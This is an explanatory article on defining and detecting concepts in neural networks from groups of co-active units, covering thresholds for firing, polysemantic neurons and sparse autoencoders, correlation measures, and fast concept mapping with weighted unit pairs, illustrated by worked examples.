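# Identifying concepts in neural networks from units that fire together

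## Concepts, units and firing together

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many simple calculations whose settings come from training. A network that finds its way through a maze has to distinguish doors from walls somewhere in those calculations, even though nobody programmed it with the concept of a door. Interpretability researchers study where and how networks make such distinctions. In some methods, they collect inputs that show a door, record which parts of the network are active on most of them, and take that group of parts to stand for "door". When the same parts are active together on a new input, the researchers conclude that it shows a door.

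### Units and activations

A neural network consists of layers of units, and the layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined in *Zoom In* (2020) uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Hinton (1989) called this its "state" or "activity level".

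Suppose three numbers describe a picture: 0.8 for vertical edges, 0.5 for yellow and 0.1 for darkness. A hidden layer of two units receives them. The first unit has weights 2, 1 and 0 and a constant of −1, so it computes 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.1 and outputs 1.1. The second has weights −1, 0 and 2 and a constant of −0.5, so it computes −0.8 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −1.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The layer's response is the pair (1.1, 0). Real layers produce longer lists of numbers. In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) studied a layer of 256 units in a network that had learned to explore a simulated maze.

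The word "firing" comes from neuroscience, where a nerve cell either sends a spike or stays silent. An artificial unit instead outputs a number for every input, and it "fires", or is active, when that number exceeds a level the researcher has chosen. The first unit above fires on the picture if the level is 0, but neither unit does if the level is 1.5. Clay and colleagues counted a unit as active when the absolute value of its activation was larger than that unit's average, which made about 8 of the 256 units active in a typical frame. Replacing every activation with 1 (firing) or 0 (silent) is called binarising. It discards a good deal of information, since activations of 1.1 and 11 both become 1 if they exceed the level.

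### From cell assemblies to distributed representations

The idea that a group of cells might carry a concept predates sizable artificial neural networks. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the cell assembly, a group of nerve cells that perceptual learning has linked into closed loops, so that activity can keep circulating after the stimulus has gone. The lecture notes *Hebb and Cell Assemblies* give "dog", "cup" and "eat" as examples of concepts that would depend on such loops. The links form because cells "repeatedly active at the same time" become associated, so that activity in one encourages activity in the other. Brown (2020) recounts in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* that Hebb called this principle an old idea and that Pavlov had speculated along similar lines in 1903.

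Hebb explained learning by proposing that joint firing changes the connections between cells. Present-day concept detectors use joint firing only as evidence about which units belong together. A researcher who looks for the "door" group in a trained network changes no connections, and the units in an ordinary layer aren't connected to one another anyway.

The other precursor is the 1980s work on distributed representations. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, argued for representing each item as a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit taking part in the patterns of many items. They contrasted this with the most obvious scheme, a local representation, in which each concept has its own unit. One attraction of distributed representations is that the network generalises automatically. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed weights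 also affect what it predicts about gorillas, because the two patterns overlap. Hinton and colleagues also imagined all apes sharing one part of their pattern and differing in the rest. Any subset of the units could then define a type of thing, and the more general the type, the smaller the subset. The methods that followed decades later work in much this way, collecting examples of a concept and keeping the part of the pattern they have in common.

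### Units that serve several concepts

One reason for a network to share units among concepts is that it can then represent more of them. With one unit per concept, 256 units can represent only 256 concepts, but the same units form 32,640 different pairs. Geometrically, the activations of two units locate an input on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. Three concepts can still fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but each then registers on the other two at half strength with the sign reversed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this packing of more concepts than units, called *superposition*, in very small networks.

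The overlap does harm only when two concepts appear in the same input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for superposition to work: few concepts are present at a time, and the network can tolerate some interference. Rare concepts are therefore the most likely to share units.

A unit is polysemantic if it fires for several concepts that people regard as unrelated. The best-known case comes from Olah and colleagues, who found a unit in an image classifier that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether a subtle likeness between cats and cars could explain this and concluded that it could not.

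Researchers disagree about how common such units are. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons (the usual name for a network's own units) by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and co-authored *Zoom In*, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of a newer language model that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many apparent oddities turn out to be outgrowths of a single job. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, so part of the disagreement is about what "firing" means.

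Groups would still be needed even if neurons were cleaner. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of one language model, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But when inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, compared 23 models at that same rise in error, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word). Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons are related to the fact. One neuron in their study promotes the name "John" both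 for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so an observer who sees it fire has to look at the other neurons firing with it to work out the subject of the text.

Image researchers had reached a similar conclusion earlier. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the standard method, which was to binarise the activations of one filter (a unit repeated across the picture) and measure how well its active area overlapped a labelled object. Weighted combinations of filters were then found to represent concepts better than single filters.

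A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a larger set of new units, only a few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the original activations from them. These new units are called SAE latents, and researchers hope that each fires for one concept, whereas a neuron might fire for several. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict a label, with a weight for each unit. Because the probe is trained separately from the network, it may pick up what Lee and colleagues describe as a mere correlation, which the network itself never uses.

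An SAE needs training, and a probe needs labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid both requirements by picking neurons to use directly as detectors of harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. SAEs also may not give a sparser description than neurons do, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

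### Co-activation and correlation

Two units are co-active on an input when both fire on it, and their co-activation is the number of inputs on which this happens. The count is easy to misread. Here are two units and ten inputs, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
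| Unit B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Unit A fires on five of ten inputs. Unit B fires on four of those five and on four of the other five, so knowing whether A fires doesn't help predict whether B does. They often fire together because B fires on eight of the ten inputs.

Three measures correct for this. Covariance takes each unit's deviation from its own average, multiplies the two deviations on every input, and averages the products. For binarised units this reduces to P(i and j) − P(i)P(j), where P is the share of inputs on which the event occurs. For A and B it is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. For A and B it is also 0. Lift is the ratio P(i and j) / (P(i)P(j)), or how many times as often the units fire together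 as they would if they were independent. For A and B it is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, which is the chance level.

Units C and D both fire only on inputs 3 and 7. Their co-activation is 2, half that of A and B, but their correlation is 1 and their lift is 0.2 / 0.04 = 5. They therefore rank below A and B by count but above them by lift or correlation.

Real layers contain units like B. In the maze network of Clay and colleagues, about 3% of the units fired on the average frame, but the busiest unit fired on 54.71% of frames. Any unrelated unit would share more than half of its firings with that one by chance. Lift has the opposite weakness, because it can be very high for units that rarely fire. If two units each fire once in 10,000 inputs, both on the same input, their lift is 10,000 even if the match is a coincidence.

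### Concepts as sets, and detectors

Testing whether a group of units matches "door" requires a definition of "door" that a computer can check. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of inputs, so "door" is the set of pictures that contain a door. Each unit also has a set, the inputs on which it fires, and a group's set is the inputs on which all its members fire. Whether the group stands for the concept then depends on how much the group's set and the concept's set overlap.

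This also shows why polysemantic units can still be useful. If one unit fires for cats and cars and another for cats and sofas, the inputs on which both fire are mostly cats. Adding another unit can only shrink this set, which removes false matches but may also remove true ones. Under conditions described later, no such group can identify certain concepts. People may also have no word for the set that remains. Zhang and colleagues found some pairs of SAE latents whose joint firing picked out a recognisable idea, and others whose joint firing meant nothing despite 18-fold co-activation.

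A concept definition is a stored group of units, along with any weights attached to them. It becomes a concept detector with the addition of a rule for deciding whether a new input matches. Usually the rule computes an evidence score, such as the share of the group's units that fire, and the concept counts as present when the score exceeds a detection threshold. Clay and colleagues' fast concept mapping works this way with pairs of units that fire together.

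Suppose someone runs a door detector on 100 labelled pictures, 20 of which show a door:

| | Door | No door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Score not above threshold | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of reported doors that are real, 16/24 or 0.67. Recall is the share of real doors that the detector reports, 16/20 or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of doorless pictures that it reports as doors, 8/80 or 0.10. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 here. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a detector that reported a door in every picture, with a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.20, would have an F1 of only 0.33.

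Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If only 10 of 1,000 pictures showed a door, the detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, would find 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, for a precision of about 7%.

Building a detector involves a series of choices, each of which limits the next. The researcher chooses a layer and which of its units to watch, then binarises those units by setting the level above which each counts as firing. The researcher then defines the group by deciding which units or pairs of units to include, whether to use labelled examples to guide the selection, and how large the group should be. Detection requires an evidence score and a threshold. The researcher tests the detector first on labelled inputs that weren't used in the definition, then by changing the group's activations in the network and checking whether the output changes too.

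## Choosing the layer, the units and the level that counts as firing

A picture produces a different list of activations in each layer of a network, so a researcher who wants to define "door" first has to choose a layer. Clay and colleagues used the last hidden layer of their maze network, which has 256 units. The picture affects the agent's action only through these units, so any door that influences the action has to affect at least some of them.

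### Where to read the activity

A language model has more places to look for units. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to that list twice. First an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token by itself. Inside the MLP, a wide row of units computes activations, and a matrix of weights compresses them into the shorter list that the MLP adds to the residual stream. When researchers talk about a language model's neurons, they usually mean the units in that wide row.

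Arora and colleagues compared using MLP activations as units with using MLP outputs. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent" and recorded how much higher it scored "are" than "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank units by their estimated effect on this difference. They then fixed all but the top-ranked units at their average values and measured how much of the difference remained on 40 new pairs. Preserving the difference took about a hundredth as many units with MLP activations as with MLP outputs, and the gap was about the same size in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

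They suggest that the reason is the nonlinear function inside the MLP, which acts on each activation separately and so makes concepts more likely to line up with single units during training. Nothing acts on the outputs one at a time, so a concept could just as well lie along any mixture of them.

The useful units may also be spread over many layers. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 influential neurons with meaningful descriptions, spread over 15 layers, when the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The two they labelled "Texas" were in layers 6 and 21, so a detector that used only one layer would include at most one of them. Combining layers is reasonable if their units represent information in similar ways, and Shone and Dunlap found, partly by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most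 of the model.

The researcher also has to choose which token to measure activity on. Suppose a model splits "Wednesday" into "Wed" and "nesday". Most language models process text from left to right, so the activity on "Wed" can't reflect the rest of the word. Reading the last token of the word solves this. When a whole sentence expresses the concept, as in a complaint, no single token is the obvious choice, and a common shortcut is to take each unit's maximum activity over the sentence.

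Taking each unit's maximum activation over a sentence can make units appear to fire together when they fired on different tokens. For example, if one unit has activations 2, 0, 0 on a three-token sentence and another has 0, 0, 2, both have a maximum of 2. Longer sentences make this problem worse because each extra token gives a unit another chance to reach a high value.

The token position changes what a detector finds, even within one short sentence. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons that help the model continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have". On "secretaries" and "near", these were generally middle-layer neurons that register whether the noun is singular or plural. On "cars", they were neurons in very late layers that register the form of the coming verb. Someone who wanted a detector for plural subjects but read the last token in a late layer would probably get one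 for plural verbs.

The same question arises in image networks, but in two dimensions. A convolutional layer applies each unit at every position in the picture, so each unit produces a map of activations instead of a single number. The researcher can take the maximum of the map, with the same risk as in a sentence, or keep the map and compare its active area with the region that shows the object. Clay and colleagues avoided the problem because each unit in their chosen layer receives the whole picture and outputs one number per frame.

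### Raw neurons or new units

A network's own neurons are only one way to describe a layer. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for cars, and another has the reverse. Two new units could replace them, one adding the two activations and the other subtracting the second from the first, each multiplied by 0.71 to preserve scale. Cats now give (0.71, 0.71) and cars give (0.71, −0.71). This change of axes loses no information, so a linear probe would separate cats from cars as well as before. But it affects a method based on which units fire, because the adding unit fires for both cats and cars.

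*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether neurons match visual concepts better than randomly chosen axes do. It used the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise places, and counted the different concepts that matched at least one unit. A full random rotation of the layer's axes reduced that count by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The neurons therefore matched more concepts than random axes did, but the result leaves open whether a well-chosen rotation would match more still.

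In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) propose explaining AlexNet through principal components instead of neurons. Principal components are new axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The most important components did better than the most important neurons on two measures of how fully an explanation captures the network's workings, and a relatively small number of them accounted for much of the variation in activity. People in a user study also found the components significantly easier to interpret.

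A larger study with human participants used a different kind of new unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, took 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most. They then applied nonnegative matrix factorization to the activity of the neuron's whole layer on those images. This method approximates a table of activations A, with a row per image and a column per neuron, as

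A ≈ Z Dᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D.

Each column of D is a weighted group of neurons, and Z records how strongly each image activates each group. (Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, or SNMF, also allows negative activations.) The researchers extracted ten groups and kept the one that was most often the strongest on the 300 images, which gave each neuron a matching group.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or group, nine that barely activated it, and two more images in between. They had to say which of the two belonged with the strongly activating set, so guessing would give 50%. On ResNet50 they were right 83.5% of the time for groups and 78.8% for neurons. Some trials were too easy because people could solve them by noticing that the contrasting images all showed monkeys, for example. In a second experiment the researchers chose contrasting images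 of the same kinds of object, and the gap widened, with 85.1% correct for groups and 76.2% for neurons. On VGG16, with the same control, participants were right 81.5% of the time for groups and 77.1% for neurons. Colin and colleagues think the control only partly solved the problem.

They also measured how close each group was to being a single neuron. For a group with weights d in a layer of p neurons, the score is

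(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A group that consists of one neuron scores 1, and a group that weights all neurons equally scores 0. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. To get a sense of the scale, a group that gave equal weight to 100 neurons in a layer of 256 and ignored the rest would score 0.40. The patterns that people recognised most easily were therefore spread over a good many neurons, which supports the idea of defining concepts by groups. The advantage of the groups also depended on the layer. People found them easier to recognise in deeper layers (a correlation of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while the trend for neurons was weaker and not statistically significant.

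The recent case for using raw neurons comes mostly from language models. Arora and colleagues compared MLP activations with SAE latents in the verb experiment described above. With a standard method for ranking units, it took somewhat more neurons than SAE latents to reproduce the model's preference. With a better ranking method, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce it almost perfectly. Using neurons also avoids an SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activity that its latents fail to capture.

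Cammarata makes the stronger claim that neurons can be interpreted one by one. The audits of the language model Qwen3-32B classified roughly 90% of neurons as having one main job and about 7% as having two related jobs, and left 2–4% unexplained. Cammarata attributes older evidence that neurons are hard to interpret to older network designs. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. The results of Colin and colleagues don't fit this explanation neatly. ResNet50 is a newer design than VGG16, yet its neurons trailed the groups by 8.9 percentage points, while VGG16's trailed by only 4.4.

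Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output when it fires, rather than what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. The two positions are compatible if a neuron usually contributes one concept at a time, but which concept varies with context.

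Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use different tests. Dey and colleagues and Colin and colleagues asked whether people can see what the images that activate a unit most strongly have in common, in image classifiers with designs from 2015 or earlier. Arora and colleagues asked how few units reproduce a behaviour, and a small set could pass that test even if nobody could interpret the individual units. They say that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. People identified the right image for a neuron more than three times in four, so none of these studies shows that neurons are useless. Researchers still dispute whether one unit's firing is enough to name the concept, or whether an observer also needs the context or the other active units.

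A detector built from groups of units doesn't need Cammarata's claim to hold in full, since polysemantic units can still single out a concept together. Shone and Dunlap's finding is of limited use here, because a detector records when a neuron fires, not what it contributes. A more practical difference between the options is how easy it is to define when a unit is firing. SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so any positive value can count as firing. Principal components vary around zero, and if the variation is symmetrical, a threshold at zero makes each of them fire on half of all inputs. Raw neurons fall between these two, and the choice of threshold matters a good deal for them.

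### Three rules applied to the same activations

The table shows made-up activations of eight units on one input, along with each unit's average over many inputs. The last three rows show which units count as firing under different rules, with 1 for firing and 0 for silent.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.9 | −2.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
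| Unit's average | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Above zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute value above the unit's average | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Among the three largest absolute values | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only units 4 and 8 fire under all three rules. The cut at zero and the cut at the average each give five firing units, and therefore ten co-active pairs, but they share only three of those pairs. A concept defined by co-active pairs would therefore be quite different under these two rules, even for the same network and input.

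A threshold of zero is the natural choice for ReLU units, which output exactly zero when their total input is zero or negative. However, it treats the weak activity of unit 6 and the strong activity of unit 4 as equal.

Clay and colleagues set the cut at each unit's own average. They preferred this to one fixed level for all units partly because they also wanted to analyse a classifier and an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input), both of which had much denser activity than the maze agent. The rule adapts to each unit. An activation of 0.9 is low for unit 1 but would be high for unit 8. However, because the rule compares the absolute value of the activation with the average, a unit with a negative average, such as unit 5, fires on every input. Comparing the absolute value with the average absolute value would prevent this. The average also depends on the inputs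 used to compute it. If half of them show doors, the averages of the door units rise, and a weakly visible door may no longer make those units fire.

The third rule is top-k selection, which counts only the k strongest units as firing. Every input then has the same number of active units, and so the same number of pairs. This isn't always desirable. In the maze network, the number of active units per frame averaged 8 but ranged from 0 to 29. A top-8 rule would count eight units as firing even in a frame where no unit stood out.

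The right k is also hard to guess from the size of the network. Tigges and colleagues, who worked with specialised sub-networks, kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models have no such sub-networks, inneratom-ai had to keep 37.9% of the neurons in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest for the same rise in prediction error. The share also depended on whether units were ranked within their own layer or across the whole model. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, inneratom-ai found that their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, counting a sub-network that processes every token, while ranking all of these neurons together required only 12%. A model needs these shares to predict text in general. A detector for one concept can use far fewer units, but a very small k may leave out the units that distinguish the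 concept from similar ones.

A percentile cut fixes how often each unit fires, whereas top-k fixes how many units fire on each input. If the level is a unit's own 97th percentile, the unit fires on 3% of inputs, so no unit is active more than half the time. Cammarata is wary of standardising neurons in this way because a neuron's natural rate of firing is something the network has learned. With a fixed rate, a neuron for a very rare concept would have to fire on many inputs that lack it, and a neuron for a common concept would miss most of its cases.

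### Negative activations in language models

Many language models use a gated MLP, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, with SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

The neuron uses its weights to compute u and the gate, g, from the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth approximation of ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and when g is negative it is a small negative number, never below about −0.28. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and u determines the sign.

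In a gated MLP, a cut at zero separates activations by sign, which indicates little about whether the neuron is active. If g = 3 and u = −2, SiLU(g) is about 2.86 and the activation is about −5.7. If g = −3 and u = −2, SiLU(g) is about −0.14 and the activation is about +0.28. A cut at zero counts only the second case as firing, although the activation in the first is about twenty times as large in magnitude.

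Strong negative activations also affect the model's output. As Shone and Dunlap explain, a neuron adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds the same list with its signs reversed. The neuron that promotes the name "John" has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so a detector that ignored negative values would miss its entire effect on "John". Such neurons aren't rare, since 13 of the 23 that Arora and colleagues selected for the Dallas question acted through negative activations.

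Taking absolute values, as Clay and colleagues did, brings these cases back but merges the two signs. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron has negative activations on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positive ones on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese, so its absolute value is high for both. Cammarata and Arora and colleagues avoid this by describing each sign separately. A researcher can do the same in a detector by splitting every neuron into two units, one that fires above a positive level and one that fires below a negative level. This doubles the number of units and roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above their 97th percentile and below their 3rd, which gives some guidance on where to set the two levels.

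### Different concepts at different levels

All the rules so far set a single level for each unit, or for each sign of its activation. Earlier work on image classifiers usually counted a unit as firing only in the top 0.5% of its activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also studied the lower activations. They sorted each unit's nonzero activations into clusters, which gave several ranges from weak to strong. For each range, they marked the parts of the pictures where the unit's activation fell within it, and searched for the combination of labels, such as "car OR bus", that best fitted those parts.

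They measured fit by intersection over union, which is the area the activity and the label share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit's activation falls within a given range on 100 pixels, a label covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

The best label changed with the activation range. Lowering the level favoured some categories of label over others, and the effect differed between a unit's weakest and strongest activations. Preliminary experiments also indicated that the network uses several ranges in its decisions, so the weaker activity isn't just noise. Researchers have kept the clusters in later work but often still emphasise the top one. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a user study with 100 participants and 60 neurons in which all the explanations concerned the highest cluster.

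Cammarata reports something similar in language models. One neuron fires for the Titanic, and its weaker activations extend to voyages in general and to steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron would suit a definition of "Titanic" if the level for firing were high, and of something more like "sea travel around 1900" if it were low. These concepts are related, so a badly chosen level makes the detector too broad or too narrow. If a neuron's strong and weak activations correspond to unrelated concepts, the detector could respond to the wrong thing.

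One remedy is to count each range as a separate unit, so that "unit 5, weak" and "unit 5, strong" can belong to different definitions. However, this leaves fewer examples in each range. With five examples of a door and five ranges per unit, a unit that responds to every door may fall in a different range each time and never look consistent.

The alternative is to use the activations themselves without binarising them, as linear probes and matrix factorization do. The researcher can then measure how strongly two units co-activate by multiplying their values. In the table, the product is 4.5 for units 4 and 8 and 0.3 for units 3 and 8, a difference that the first two rules erase. But unit 4 averages 2.8 and would produce large products with almost any partner on almost any input, so the researcher has to rescale each unit before comparing pairs. Negative values cause trouble here too. Units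 2 and 7 have a product of +1.44 because both are negative, and the product alone doesn't distinguish them from two units that are both strongly positive.

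## Defining and detecting a concept by pairs of units that fire together

Fast concept mapping (FCM), the method of Clay and colleagues, binarises a layer's activations before comparing units. The product for a pair is 1 if both units fire and 0 otherwise, so a unit with very large activations can't dominate the result. FCM defines a concept by the pairs that fire together most often across a few examples. According to *Viviane Clay on Sparse and Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* (2020), a summary of an early talk by the research company Numenta, Clay aimed to identify "a minimal set of co-occurring activations" for an object.

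### From examples to an evidence score

A researcher with a few pictures of doors builds the definition as follows:

1. For each picture, write the layer's activity as a vector b, with 1 for every firing unit and 0 for every silent one.
2. Form the outer product b bᵀ. This is a table with a row and a column for each unit, and the entry in row i and column j is 1 only if units i and j both fire. Add up the tables of all the pictures to get C = Σ b bᵀ.
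3. Ignore the diagonal of C, which counts how often each unit fires by itself, and keep the N pairs with the highest counts.
4. Divide each of the N counts by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1.

For a new input x, binarised in the same way, the evidence score is

E(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, summed over the N stored pairs,

which is the total weight of the stored pairs that are active. The detector declares the concept present if E(x) exceeds the detection threshold.

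Suppose a layer has six units, and three pictures of doors activate units {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 6}. The sum of the three outer products is:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With N = 3, the definition consists of the pairs 1–2, 1–4 and 2–4. Their counts are 3, 2 and 2, so their weights are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Three new inputs then score as follows:

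| Active units | Active stored pairs | Evidence | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1–2 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | present | present |
| {2, 4, 5} | 2–4 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | present | absent |
| {1, 5} | none | 0 | absent | absent |

Units 1 and 5 fired together only once, in the second picture, so that pair isn't in the definition. If N had been 4, five pairs with a count of 1 would have tied for last place. Ties are common when there are few examples. For instance, a single picture with eight active units gives 28 pairs, all with the same count.

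The examples used to define a concept don't necessarily fit the definition well. The first and third pictures of doors score 1, but the second activates only the pair 1–2 and scores 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject it.

Clay and colleagues illustrate the method with a concept defined by ten pairs of units. Six of the pairs are active on a new input, giving an evidence score of 0.66. The score would be 0.60 if all ten pairs had equal weight, so the six active pairs must have a higher average weight than the other four. This means that the units in the active pairs fired together on more of the examples, on average.

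### Single units, pairs and triplets

The same procedure works with single units or with groups of three, and Clay and colleagues tried both as well as pairs. The larger the combination, the more sharply the score falls when part of the activity is missing. Suppose five units characterise doors, and a definition gives equal weight to every single unit, every pair or every triplet among them:

| Units firing | Score from single units | Score from pairs | Score from triplets |
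|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores in the table depend only on how many of the five units fire, so a detector based on single units could make the same decisions as one based on pairs if the researcher adjusted its threshold. The table therefore does not show an advantage for pairs. In the six-unit example above, single units also rank the new inputs in the same order as pairs do. The three most frequent units are 1, 2 and 4, with weights of 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, and the new inputs score 0.75, 0.63 and 0.38.

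Pairs do add something to single units when the definition leaves out some of the pairs among its units. Suppose nearby doors activate units 1 and 2, distant doors activate units 3 and 4, and the definition consists of the pairs 1–2 and 3–4. An input that activates only units 1 and 3, or only units 2 and 4, scores 0. No weighting of single units can score both of these wrong combinations below both right ones, because the scores of {1, 3} and {2, 4} would add up to the same total as those of {1, 2} and {3, 4}. At least one wrong combination would therefore score at least as high as the weaker right one.

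Researchers knew of this limit on single units in the 1960s. Minsky and Papert analysed it in terms of masks, where a mask outputs 1 if every unit in a chosen subset fires. Longuet-Higgins, Willshaw and Buneman explain the central theorem in a review reprinted in Willshaw's thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971). With the right masks and weights, a threshold on the weighted sum of their outputs can reproduce any division of a set of patterns into two classes. FCM uses masks of two units, which can express more divisions than single units can, but not every division.

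For example, suppose three pictures activate {1, 2, 7}, {2, 3, 8} and {1, 3, 9}, and the definition keeps all nine pairs. Each picture scores 3/9. An input that activates {1, 2, 3} also scores 3/9, because each of its pairs occurred in one of the pictures, although the three units never fired together. Using triplets would distinguish this input from the real examples.

Triplets recur less reliably than pairs. If each unit in a group fires on 80% of door pictures, independently of the others, then a given pair fires on 64% of them and a given triplet on 51%. In the six-unit example, only the triplet 1–2–4 occurs more than once, and a definition based on it would give all three new inputs a score of 0. A layer of 256 units also has about 2.8 million triplets, 85 times its number of pairs, so with a handful of examples a researcher would often have to choose among many tied triplets.

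### Learning from positive examples only

A linear probe and a support vector machine both need pictures without doors as well as pictures of doors. A support vector machine is a classifier that finds the widest gap between two labelled groups. When Clay and colleagues compared a support vector machine with FCM, they gave the support vector machine five negative examples. FCM needs none, because it describes what the doors have in common instead of finding a boundary.

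The method also doesn't adjust weights step by step to reduce an error. The weights are counts, so the order of the examples makes no difference. To include another picture of a door, the researcher adds its outer product to C and selects the top pairs again. Each concept has its own table, so defining "key" doesn't change the definition of "door".

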